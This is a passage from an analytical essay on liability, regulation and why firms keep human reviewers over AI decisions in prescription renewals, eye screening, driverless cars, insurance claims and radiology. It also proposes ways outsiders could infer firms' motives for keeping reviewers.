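The state refused the next day. Officials explained in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. Without the physicians, the state would have had a much weaker answer to the board, so they had a value to Doctronic that the retention condition leaves out.

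In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA Health Forum, warns that patients who renew online may miss checks for other health problems, even if every renewal is correct. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to get patients to come in for those checks.

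Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a physician still had to approve every renewal as of October 2026. A phase designed for 250 patients had lasted about nine months, so either fewer than 250 patients had used the system or the state was not yet satisfied. Doctronic has a strong financial reason to finish the phase, because if a physician costs $150 an hour, the $4 fee pays for only 96 seconds of their time.

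### What a company has to show

Utah has since set clearer conditions for other companies. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three new pilots. In one, Nolla Health's app studies photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams, including first prescriptions. Before oversight is relaxed, the AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not miss any case in which it should stop and call a physician. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate, based on the first physician's judgement, would fail a 95% test, while its 97% rate would pass, so how a regulator counts agreement can matter as much as the threshold it sets.

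According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians check the prescriptions of Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, they check prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then they check a monthly sample of at least 10%. The licensing board, which had complained about Doctronic, met Nolla before the pilot began and chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

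A few hundred patients can't show that serious errors are rare. If a system makes a serious error with probability p in each case, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5% as long as p is below roughly 3/n. A perfect record over 100 patients is therefore compatible with serious errors in nearly 3% of cases. Over 250 patients the limit is about 1.2%, and over 1,250 it is about 0.24%. These figures also assume that the physicians notice every serious error, but expert reviewers in experiments mostly caught a third to a half of an AI's mistakes.

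An error rate of 1% may be tolerable for acne cream, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner. The state office proposed that Doctronic's patients on drugs such as apixaban, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding, should have to see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Officials were therefore proposing more human review for the riskiest renewals while preparing to reduce it for the others.

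Utah's agreements do not settle who pays. Holland & Knight notes that the three new agreements do not protect the companies or their clinicians from lawsuits, and leave the professional standard of care unchanged. The firm's later alert, *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), concludes that states are willing to let AI deliver some care but expect licensed people to remain accountable for it.

### Eye screening without a doctor

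IDx-DR, software that its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. No physician reads the image before the patient gets the result. The FDA authorised the software in April 2018, the first time the agency had allowed an AI to make a diagnosis on its own in any field of medicine.

The authorisation allows clinics to use the software only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from a particular camera. The software gives one of two results: the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

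Before the authorisation, the company tested the software at 10 primary care sites. Among 819 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. At those rates, if a clinic screened 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had the disease, the software would send about 87 of them to a specialist, along with about 84 people without it. It would tell the other 13 people with the disease to come back in a year. The specialist would catch the false alarms, but nobody would check the 13 missed cases.

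IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, took out malpractice insurance and accepted liability for wrong diagnoses by its retinal imaging software when clinics use it as the label directs. The American Medical Association has since also taken the position that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures. Most family doctors have no training in reading photographs of the retina. Without the indemnity, they would be liable for diagnoses they could not check, and it would make sense for them to pay a specialist to review every image.

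The maker accepts liability only for uses that the software's label allows. If a nurse screens someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, the clinic may have to bear the loss itself. The maker has therefore kept some control over how people use its software, even though it no longer requires a physician's signature.

Clinics used to send these patients to an eye specialist, and many never went, so the software mostly replaced an examination that might not have happened. That makes it hard to say that the software removed a human reviewer. It also creates work for specialists whenever it finds disease.

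The indemnity did not lead to quick adoption of the software either. Kevin Wu and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims up to mid-2023 and found about 15,000 under the billing code for this kind of screening, which also covers rival products. Nearly 30 million Americans have a diagnosis of diabetes, and most of them should have regular eye exams. Even if the database missed most of the screenings, the software reached only a small fraction of these patients.

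Payment may have been part of the problem, because a clinic that isn't paid for using the machine has little reason to adopt it, whoever is liable for its mistakes. Holland & Knight explains that Medicare's fee schedule pays for clinicians' work at each visit, while most of the cost of autonomous software comes before anyone uses it. In July 2026 Medicare's administrators proposed a separate category for software-based services, and the retinal tests are among the 21 services it would include.

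### Cars that need a driver, and cars that don't

In driving, who pays for a crash depends on who is supposed to be watching the road. Engineers grade automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within the area and conditions it was designed for.

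Drivers are usually liable for crashes at level 2, but a Florida case shows how much liability can remain with the maker. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo using Autopilot, its level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million. It found McGee, the driver, two thirds at fault and Tesla one third, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. The driver's duty to supervise spared Tesla most of the compensatory damages, but it didn't prevent a punitive award larger than the full compensatory award. Uber fared much better after the Tempe crash, although that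 was a criminal case.

Some insurers treat supervised driving software as safer than a person driving without it. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners that charges about half as much per mile while the car's Full Self-Driving software is on. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year at 10 cents a mile, and uses the software for half of them, would pay about $900 a year instead of $1,200. Because a driver must still supervise the software, Lemonade's claims will provide little evidence of how safely the car would drive alone.

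Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused while the system was driving. Drive Pilot, a level 3 system, went on sale in Germany in 2022 and later in parts of the United States. The American version worked only on mapped motorways, in daylight, in heavy traffic and at up to 40 miles an hour. The driver could watch a film but had to stay awake and be ready to take the wheel within about ten seconds.

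Although Mercedes had accepted liability, it still needed a person in the driver's seat for situations the software could not handle. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the company would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build. Having to take over within ten seconds probably made the freedom to look away worth much less to buyers. Mercedes turned instead to an improved system that drivers have to supervise.

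Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the company answers for how they drive. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and from Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with what insurers would expect from human drivers in the same places. Human drivers would have led to about 78 claims for property damage and 26 for bodily injury, while Waymo's cars led to 9 and 2.

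Claims are a good measure because an insurer counts them only when someone else seeks compensation. But two injury claims are too few to give a precise rate, Waymo chooses where its cars go, and its staff co-wrote the comparison. People also remain in the system, since a car that can't interpret a situation can ask remote staff for advice.

Waymo had to do more than accept liability before it could run cars without a human driver. It tested its cars with safety drivers for years. In California it needed a permit for driverless testing, and the state requires companies to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages.

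Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how a vehicle drives, but only once the government has authorised the vehicle to drive itself. To be authorised, it must be able to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. While the system is on, the person in the driving seat, whom the law calls the user-in-charge, cannot be guilty of offences such as careless driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car gives a valid signal to do so.

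Under an earlier law from 2018, victims in Britain do not have to prove which party was careless. The insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates them directly and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. Until the government authorises a car, its driver must supervise it and is responsible for it, whatever its maker has promised.

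### Europe's new rule for defective software

The European Union adopted a new product liability directive in October 2024 that treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is strictly liable to the people the product injures. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Member states have until that date to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft only in September 2025.

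Injured people still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. The directive makes this easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A maker also stays responsible for defects that its updates introduce, and for some dangers it could have removed with a security update.

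A human reviewer protects the maker less under these rules than under the American learned-intermediary doctrine. If a hospital's radiologist carelessly approves a defective reading, the maker still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the hospital. The directive also forbids companies to exclude or limit this liability by contract, so terms like Doctronic's would not protect the maker. The maker can still argue that the product was not defective. Selling the software as an assistant gives the maker some legal protection, because software for use under a doctor's supervision need not be perfect.

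The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and it protects only individuals. If software wrongly refuses a customer's insurance claim, the directive doesn't help the customer, so an insurer such as Allianz has the same reasons as before to employ an adjuster. The directive could matter more to a hospital, since a patient who can collect from the maker has less need to sue the hospital.

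National law still governs claims that the operator was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have helped claimants by letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that an operator's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European hospitals sued for negligence can therefore still point to a human reviewer as evidence of care, though how far that helps them depends on the country.

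### How to divide the loss between maker and user

Lawmakers could also divide the loss between both parties. The economists Marie Obidzinski and Yves Oytana (2025) study how best to do this when a decision based on an AI's prediction harms a third party. In their model, the maker decides how much to invest in the AI's safety and what price to charge. The user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into their own judgement.

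If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best liability rule is to make them pay for all the harm. The maker still has a reason to make the AI safer, because users will pay more for a safer one. Suppose each error causes $10,000 of harm, a basic AI errs in 2% of decisions and a safer version in 1%, and the safer version costs the maker $60 more per decision. Users then expect to lose $200 per decision with the basic version and $100 with the safer one. They will pay up to $100 extra for the safer version, so the maker builds it. They also have reason to check the AI's output, because they pay for each mistake they miss.

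Now suppose users believe that both versions err half as often as they really do. They expect to save only $50 by choosing the safer one, which is less than the $60 it costs. The maker therefore sells the basic version, and people suffer twice as many errors as they would with the safer one.

If the law splits the loss equally, the safer version saves the maker $50 per decision in compensation. Users, who now bear half the loss and still underestimate it, will pay $25 more for the safer version. The total of $75 exceeds the added cost of $60, so the maker builds it. This is the argument for shared liability in Obidzinski and Oytana's model, in which a maker could otherwise profit from its customers' misplaced trust by spending too little on safety.

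When the AI's maker or operator shares liability, a user who pays half as much for a missed error has half as much reason to look for it. In the illustration, users who overrate the AI already expect half the true number of errors, so with half the liability they see only a quarter of the real benefit of checking. Lawmakers therefore face a tradeoff between making products safer and keeping users attentive.

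The argument depends on people overrating the AI. The research on automation bias gives some reason to expect this, since doctors accepted wrong advice when it came with a plausible citation. But people can also underrate a model, as many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did after seeing it make mistakes. A hospital that keeps good records of its software's errors may judge the software well enough for full user liability to work. Patients or small firms buying an AI tool for the first time probably won't.

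### Which comes first, the promise or the record?

Of these companies, IDx and Waymo removed the person on the spot. Both had agreed to take responsibility for errors, but they also had a regulator's permission and results that supported it. Mercedes offered to pay for errors but kept the driver. Doctronic bought insurance before it had shown that its AI could work without physicians, and the state kept them in place. This suggests that in medicine and driving, a company that promises to pay for errors can remove the person only if it also has a regulator's permission and a record of performance.

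There are too few cases to separate the effects of the three conditions. A company that expects its system to make few errors can accept liability cheaply, and a regulator is more likely to approve such a system. The promise may therefore be a sign of a good record, much as Bauer argues that a guarantee reveals a competent firm, and might have little effect of its own. IDx is the strongest evidence that the promise matters, because family doctors who cannot read a retinal photograph would otherwise have taken on a risk they could not assess.

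Where the law leaves firms free to automate, they can do so without anyone else accepting liability. Allianz handed almost half of its German pet insurance claims to software while remaining liable for every wrong refusal. No regulator had to approve each step, and an error costs little, so the insurer could let the software decide as soon as the software's results were good enough.

People may also stay involved after the law stops requiring them to approve each decision. In Doctronic's last phase, its physicians will still check at least 5% of renewals each month and handle the cases the AI refers to them. The company could choose to check more than the state requires. If a wrong renewal cost it $2,000 on average and a check cost $4, checking every renewal would pay for itself through accuracy alone only if the physicians prevented at least one error per 500 renewals.

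## How can an outsider tell why a firm keeps its reviewers?

Outsiders can't tell why a firm keeps its reviewers if the law requires them. Utah, for example, currently requires physicians to check every prescription renewal at Doctronic. If the state lets the company stop checking every renewal and it continues to do so, outsiders will learn something about why it wants physicians. A firm that does more than the law requires must have some other reason, so outsiders need to know exactly how much each law requires.

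### What the laws require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let people ask for human intervention and contest the result. Some firms can therefore automate their decisions and keep a few staff for customers who object.

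Germany's data protection act also lets an insurer settle a claim by software alone if it gives the customer what they asked for. That may be part of why software handles almost half of Allianz's German pet insurance claims.

Having a person who merely follows the machine may not satisfy Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender's staff formally decide on the loan.

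Article 22 remains in force, but the European Commission has proposed changing it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The GDPR changes listed in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* don't include Article 22. Nothing is final, because talks with the European Parliament will begin only when its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

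Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, to a degree that fits the risk. Under another article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical trait, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

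These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. According to the business federation FEDIL, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the stand-alone group. An insurer that uses AI to handle claims for spoiled food would fall outside that group.

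California has a stricter rule for a narrower set of decisions. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical question, may refuse care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A state law in force since January 2025 makes explicit that an AI tool can't make that decision. The rule covers only refusals, so an insurer may still approve requests automatically.

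A firm can satisfy any of these laws on paper with a reviewer who does almost nothing. States such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are writing human review into their rules, but Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that oversight of government AI could become "procedural theater". A documented example from health insurance shows how that might happen in a business.

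### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on how the American health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Cigna's software, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it appropriate. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to refuse. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

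According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that pace.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying small claims was cheaper. PxDx changed that by making the doctor's review almost free.

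Cigna's 2014 decision to add a nerve test to the list shows the effect. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. Staff estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each refusal had cost $200 to process, Cigna would have lost money by refusing. But at 1.2 seconds per refusal, the doctors would need about six hours a year for all of them.

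The retention condition assumes that errors cost the firm money, but a wrong refusal can be profitable. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. If all of them won, the company would still keep an average of about $332 on each $350 claim it wrongly refused, before the cost of handling appeals. L is therefore negative, and a reviewer who caught these errors would reduce the company's profit even if the wage were zero.

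One patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, did appeal when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency, although the disputed test had found one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his file and decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor spent longer on the case but still made the wrong decision when applying Cigna's criteria.

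Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, Cigna says that PxDx speeds up the approval of covered services and sends the remaining claims to its doctors. It says the doctors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they agree to a refusal. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and says its doctors do overturn refusals when patients supply more information.

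Cigna's patients sued in California in 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of review by a medical director because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, which would let a machine decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. At that stage a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible, so no court has yet ruled that Cigna broke the law.

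*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. In the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the two sides had proposed finishing their written arguments on that question in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in both cases are sharing evidence.

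### What each motive predicts

Reviewers' signatures on refusals are poor evidence of motive, because a firm might collect them either to satisfy the law or to have somebody to blame. But the firm's motive should affect which cases get a reviewer, who the reviewer is, and what would make the firm stop using reviewers.

| Motive | Cases that get a reviewer | How the reviewer works | Who the reviewer is | When review changes |
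|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Uncertain or expensive ones | Has time and extra information, and overrules the AI when it is wrong | Whoever catches the most errors | The AI does better alone |
| Blame | Every case that could lead to a claim | Signs by name and rarely overrules | A licensed professional outside the payroll | Liability moves to someone else |
| Insurance | Those the policy mentions | Does and records what the insurer asks | Anyone the insurer accepts | The policy renews on new terms |
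| Reputation | Those customers notice | Deals with customers or appears in advertising | Someone customers can see or reach | Customers stop caring |
| Law | Those the law lists | Does at least the legal minimum | Anyone the law accepts | The law changes or the firm gets a waiver |

Cigna's reviews fit the last row best. Software approved claims with the right codes, while doctors signed the refusals, as many states require. The doctors were employees, so vicarious liability limited what Cigna could gain by blaming them, and customers hardly saw the doctors. Cigna also sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. A company that employed doctors for accuracy would presumably also have tracked how often appeals reversed their decisions.

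The number of overrides is harder to interpret than it looks. In the notation of the retention condition, a reviewer changes a share

o = pc + (1 − p)f

of all the AI's outputs. In the earlier example, reviewers caught half of the errors and spoiled 0.1% of correct outputs. They would change 2.6% of decisions when the AI was wrong 5% of the time, but only 0.15% when it was wrong 0.1% of the time. Fifteen changes in 10,000 decisions could therefore come from a careful reviewer of an excellent AI or from an inattentive reviewer of a bad one.

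An outsider who knows both the override rate and the AI's error rate can calculate an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Every corrected error is an override, so this share can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If the AI errs in 5% of cases and reviewers change 0.1% of its outputs, they catch at most 2% of its errors. A regulator could estimate the error rate by having independent experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers.

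A low catch rate doesn't prove a bad motive, because a firm may want accuracy and fail to get it. Spatola found that people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A better sign is how the firm responds when it learns that its reviewers miss errors. A firm that wants accuracy should give the reviewers more time, redesign their task or remove them.

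Firms sometimes discourage overrides outright. UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, is being sued over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, internal documents from the subsidiary that built it set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. The patients' lawyers say that about 90% of the refusals of coverage were reversed on appeal, which makes it hard to defend the target on the grounds that staff usually did worse when they departed from the algorithm, as reviewers of strong software sometimes do.

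The reversal rate probably overstates the error rate, because only about 0.2% of patients appealed and those with strong cases were likelier to do so. Figures for all of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the public insurer, give a rough lower bound on errors. In 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed against about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. At least 300,000 refusals, or nearly one in ten, were therefore overturned, not counting mistakes that nobody challenged. These figures include refusals that involved no algorithm.

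### American radiology

Radiology seems like a good place to apply the table, because hospitals have had capable software for years. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. By 2025, according to Works in Progress, training places had reached a record 1,208, vacancy rates were at all-time highs, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose about 36% over those ten years, so the real increase in pay was nearer 9%.

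Hospitals have a licensed radiologist sign every reading, and many of those radiologists are contractors. Both facts match the blame row. But the FDA requires a physician's reading with most radiology software, so hospitals would do the same whatever their motives.

Pay and vacancies are even less informative, because they depend on how much work there is as well as on who must do it. Roughly,

radiologists needed = scans × share read by a person × hours per scan ÷ hours each radiologist spends reading

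The motives in the table concern only the second term, the share of scans that a person reads, and for most scans the law requires that share to be 100%. If AI cut the time per scan by 20% while the number of scans grew by 30%, hospitals would need 4% more radiologists, even if they wanted to stop having people read most of the scans.

Growing demand for scans can offset faster reading, but it may not. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and the hospital laid none of them off. In the United States, scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. If American productivity had risen by 27%, the work of reading scans would still have grown by about a quarter, while a rise of 98% would have cut it by about a fifth.

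Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, gives two reasons for the growth. Older people have scans at least twice as often as everyone else, and the baby boomers are getting old. Emergency doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. In this case fear of blame keeps radiologists employed, but it is the fear of the doctors who order the scans, and the hospital might be just as safe if software read them.

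Radiologists' duties other than reading images matter less than people sometimes claim. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that found radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A commenter objected that the remaining time included meals, teaching, and procedures that only some radiologists perform. Software that halved reading time would free 18% of the day for a radiologist who spends 36% of it reading, and 30% for one who spends 60%. Other duties limit how many radiologists a hospital could dismiss, but they are no reason to have a person check the software's readings.

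The software's weaknesses are one reason to keep human reviewers for the sake of accuracy. Its performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from a hospital other than the one where it was developed. Among models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from a single hospital. Most models detect one condition in one kind of image, and about 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of scans. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would still need people to read the remaining scans.

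Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One that AI's false alarms and fabrications give him more decisions to make every day. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 46% of radiologists said AI's accuracy met their expectations. These are the opinions of people whose jobs are at stake, but the drop in AI's performance at new hospitals was measured.

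Malpractice clauses that require a physician's signature explain little as long as the FDA requires a physician anyway. Law and unreliable software best explain why a person reads each scan. Growing demand best explains why radiologists are scarce and well paid.

### A hospital chief who wants to use fewer radiologists

Employers occasionally state what they would do without a legal requirement. Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel on 25 March 2026 that if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge, "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." He was discussing the rising cost of radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology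 work* (2026) describes a plan in which AI would read mammograms and X-rays first, and radiologists would step in only when something looked abnormal.

If Katz means this, neither blame nor insurance is the main reason his hospitals keep a radiologist on each of those images. But he was speaking before any regulator had let his hospitals drop the radiologist's signature. Once they could, their lawyers and insurers would have to decide what they thought of unsigned readings, and Katz might change his mind.

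Katz's plan also differs from what the accuracy motive predicts. A firm that wanted accuracy would send radiologists the images the software is most likely to get wrong, including some that look normal. Under his plan, radiologists would mostly filter out false alarms, and a cancer that the software missed would go unread, as missed cases do in automated eye screening.

Radiologists objected strongly. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful. Doctors Council (2026), which represents physicians in Katz's hospitals, wrote that technology should strengthen professional judgement, not replace it. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* cites a more specific objection, Stanford researchers' finding that AI imaging tools can produce diagnoses for X-rays they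 never analysed.

The most detailed reply came from Rishi Seth, a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, he argues that without a radiologist nobody clearly answers for a mistake, because the hospital, the doctor who ordered the scan and the vendor can each dispute responsibility, and vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. Seth has a commercial interest in this view, because his company sells to radiologists and the practices that employ them.

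Seth also puts radiologists' salaries at less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. A hospital that spends $1 billion a year would save less than $10 million even if it dismissed every radiologist, and one badly handled group of lawsuits could cost that much. The 1% figure may be too low for some hospitals because it leaves out contracted radiologists, who aren't on the payroll.

Both men agree that the law now prevents the change, but they disagree about what hospitals would do if it didn't. Europe may offer some evidence, because in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. The number of hospitals that let it report alone would be a better guide to their motives than American vacancy rates, although some countries' rules may still require a doctor's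 report.

### Events that could separate the motives

A natural experiment is an event outside firms' control that changes conditions for some firms and leaves similar ones alone. Researchers can compare the two groups before and after. Suppose a state raises the damages that injured patients can collect, and its radiologists go from spending 4.0 minutes on a scan to 4.6. In a neighbouring state with no new law, the time rises from 4.0 to 4.2 minutes. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes, 0.4 minutes, provided the states would otherwise have followed the same trend.

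American states have changed their limits on malpractice damages many times. California capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 from 1975 to 2022, and the cap is now rising yearly towards $750,000, or $1 million if the patient dies. A higher cap raises the loss from each error, L, which increases both the accuracy gain and the blame gain, so researchers would have to look at how hospitals respond to tell these motives apart. More reading time and more justified overrides would suggest that hospitals want accuracy, while a shift from employed to contracted radiologists would suggest that they want to move the blame.

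Economists have already used these laws to study related questions. Kessler and McClellan (1996) found in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* that hospital spending on elderly heart patients was 5% to 9% lower in states that directly limited malpractice liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering care that protected them without helping patients much. Galasso and Luo (2017) found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* that there were fewer medical device patents after states limited healthcare providers' liability. This complicates the prediction about reviewers, since a hospital facing larger lawsuits might buy better software instead of paying for more human checking.

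An outsider could use the AI exclusions that American insurers began adding in 2026 to test whether firms keep reviewers for insurance reasons. State regulators approved the exclusions on different dates, but approval doesn't show that an insurer uses them. Policy renewal dates also vary, and they probably have little to do with how firms use AI. A firm whose policy renews in January can lose its AI cover eleven months before a similar firm whose policy renews in December.

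An insurance policy that excludes all losses from automated decisions gives a firm a reason to keep reviewers only if they catch errors. A policy that covers these losses only when someone has reviewed the decision also gives it a reason to keep reviewers who merely sign. If firms respond to the second kind of policy by adding signatures without adding review time, they are probably keeping reviewers for the insurance.

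EU countries may also start applying the new product liability directive at different times, because they often miss the deadline for writing directives into national law. If hospitals keep radiologists partly to deflect lawsuits, human review should decline first in countries where patients can most easily claim from the software maker instead. The comparison will be messy, because hospitals will keep using older software that the directive doesn't cover. Sweden, Denmark and Finland could serve as a check, because patients there collect compensation without proving that a doctor was at fault, which leaves hospitals less blame to shift.

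The delay to the AI Act offers a way to test whether a firm keeps reviewers because the law requires them. A lender that hired overseers for August 2026 and dismissed them after the postponement evidently wanted them for compliance. One that kept them through the extra 16 months had some other use for them, or did not want to rehire later. Many firms had probably put off hiring, though, because the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

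American health insurance allows a sharper comparison. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules such as California's, so the same insurer may be legally required to use a physician for some claims but not others. If it reviews both kinds the same way, the state rule probably isn't why it keeps the physicians. A researcher would first have to check the plans' own terms, since Cigna's plans promised review by a medical director regardless of state law.

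### Asking the firms

A survey would be simpler, but firms may not answer it honestly. The hiring managers in Robert Half's poll could admit without much embarrassment that they had underestimated the need for oversight. Few managers would tell a pollster that they wanted somebody to blame, and some may not realise that this is their reason.

A survey method called the list experiment can estimate how many managers keep reviewers for a reason they would be embarrassed to admit. Half of the managers, chosen at random, see four ordinary reasons for keeping a reviewer and report only how many apply to them. The others see the same four plus "to have someone who can be held responsible". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, the extra reason applies to about 30% of managers, and nobody has had to admit it. The estimate is imprecise unless thousands of managers take part, and it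 can't detect a reason that managers don't admit even to themselves.

Lawsuits can uncover the reasons firms gave internally at the time. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case, and lawyers for both sides have questioned its staff under oath. Most of that material will stay confidential unless one side relies on it in open court. The parties proposed May 2027 as the deadline for most remaining motions, so outsiders may see some of it before the trial. But evidence from a company that its patients sued is a poor guide to firms whose reviewers work well enough that nobody complains.
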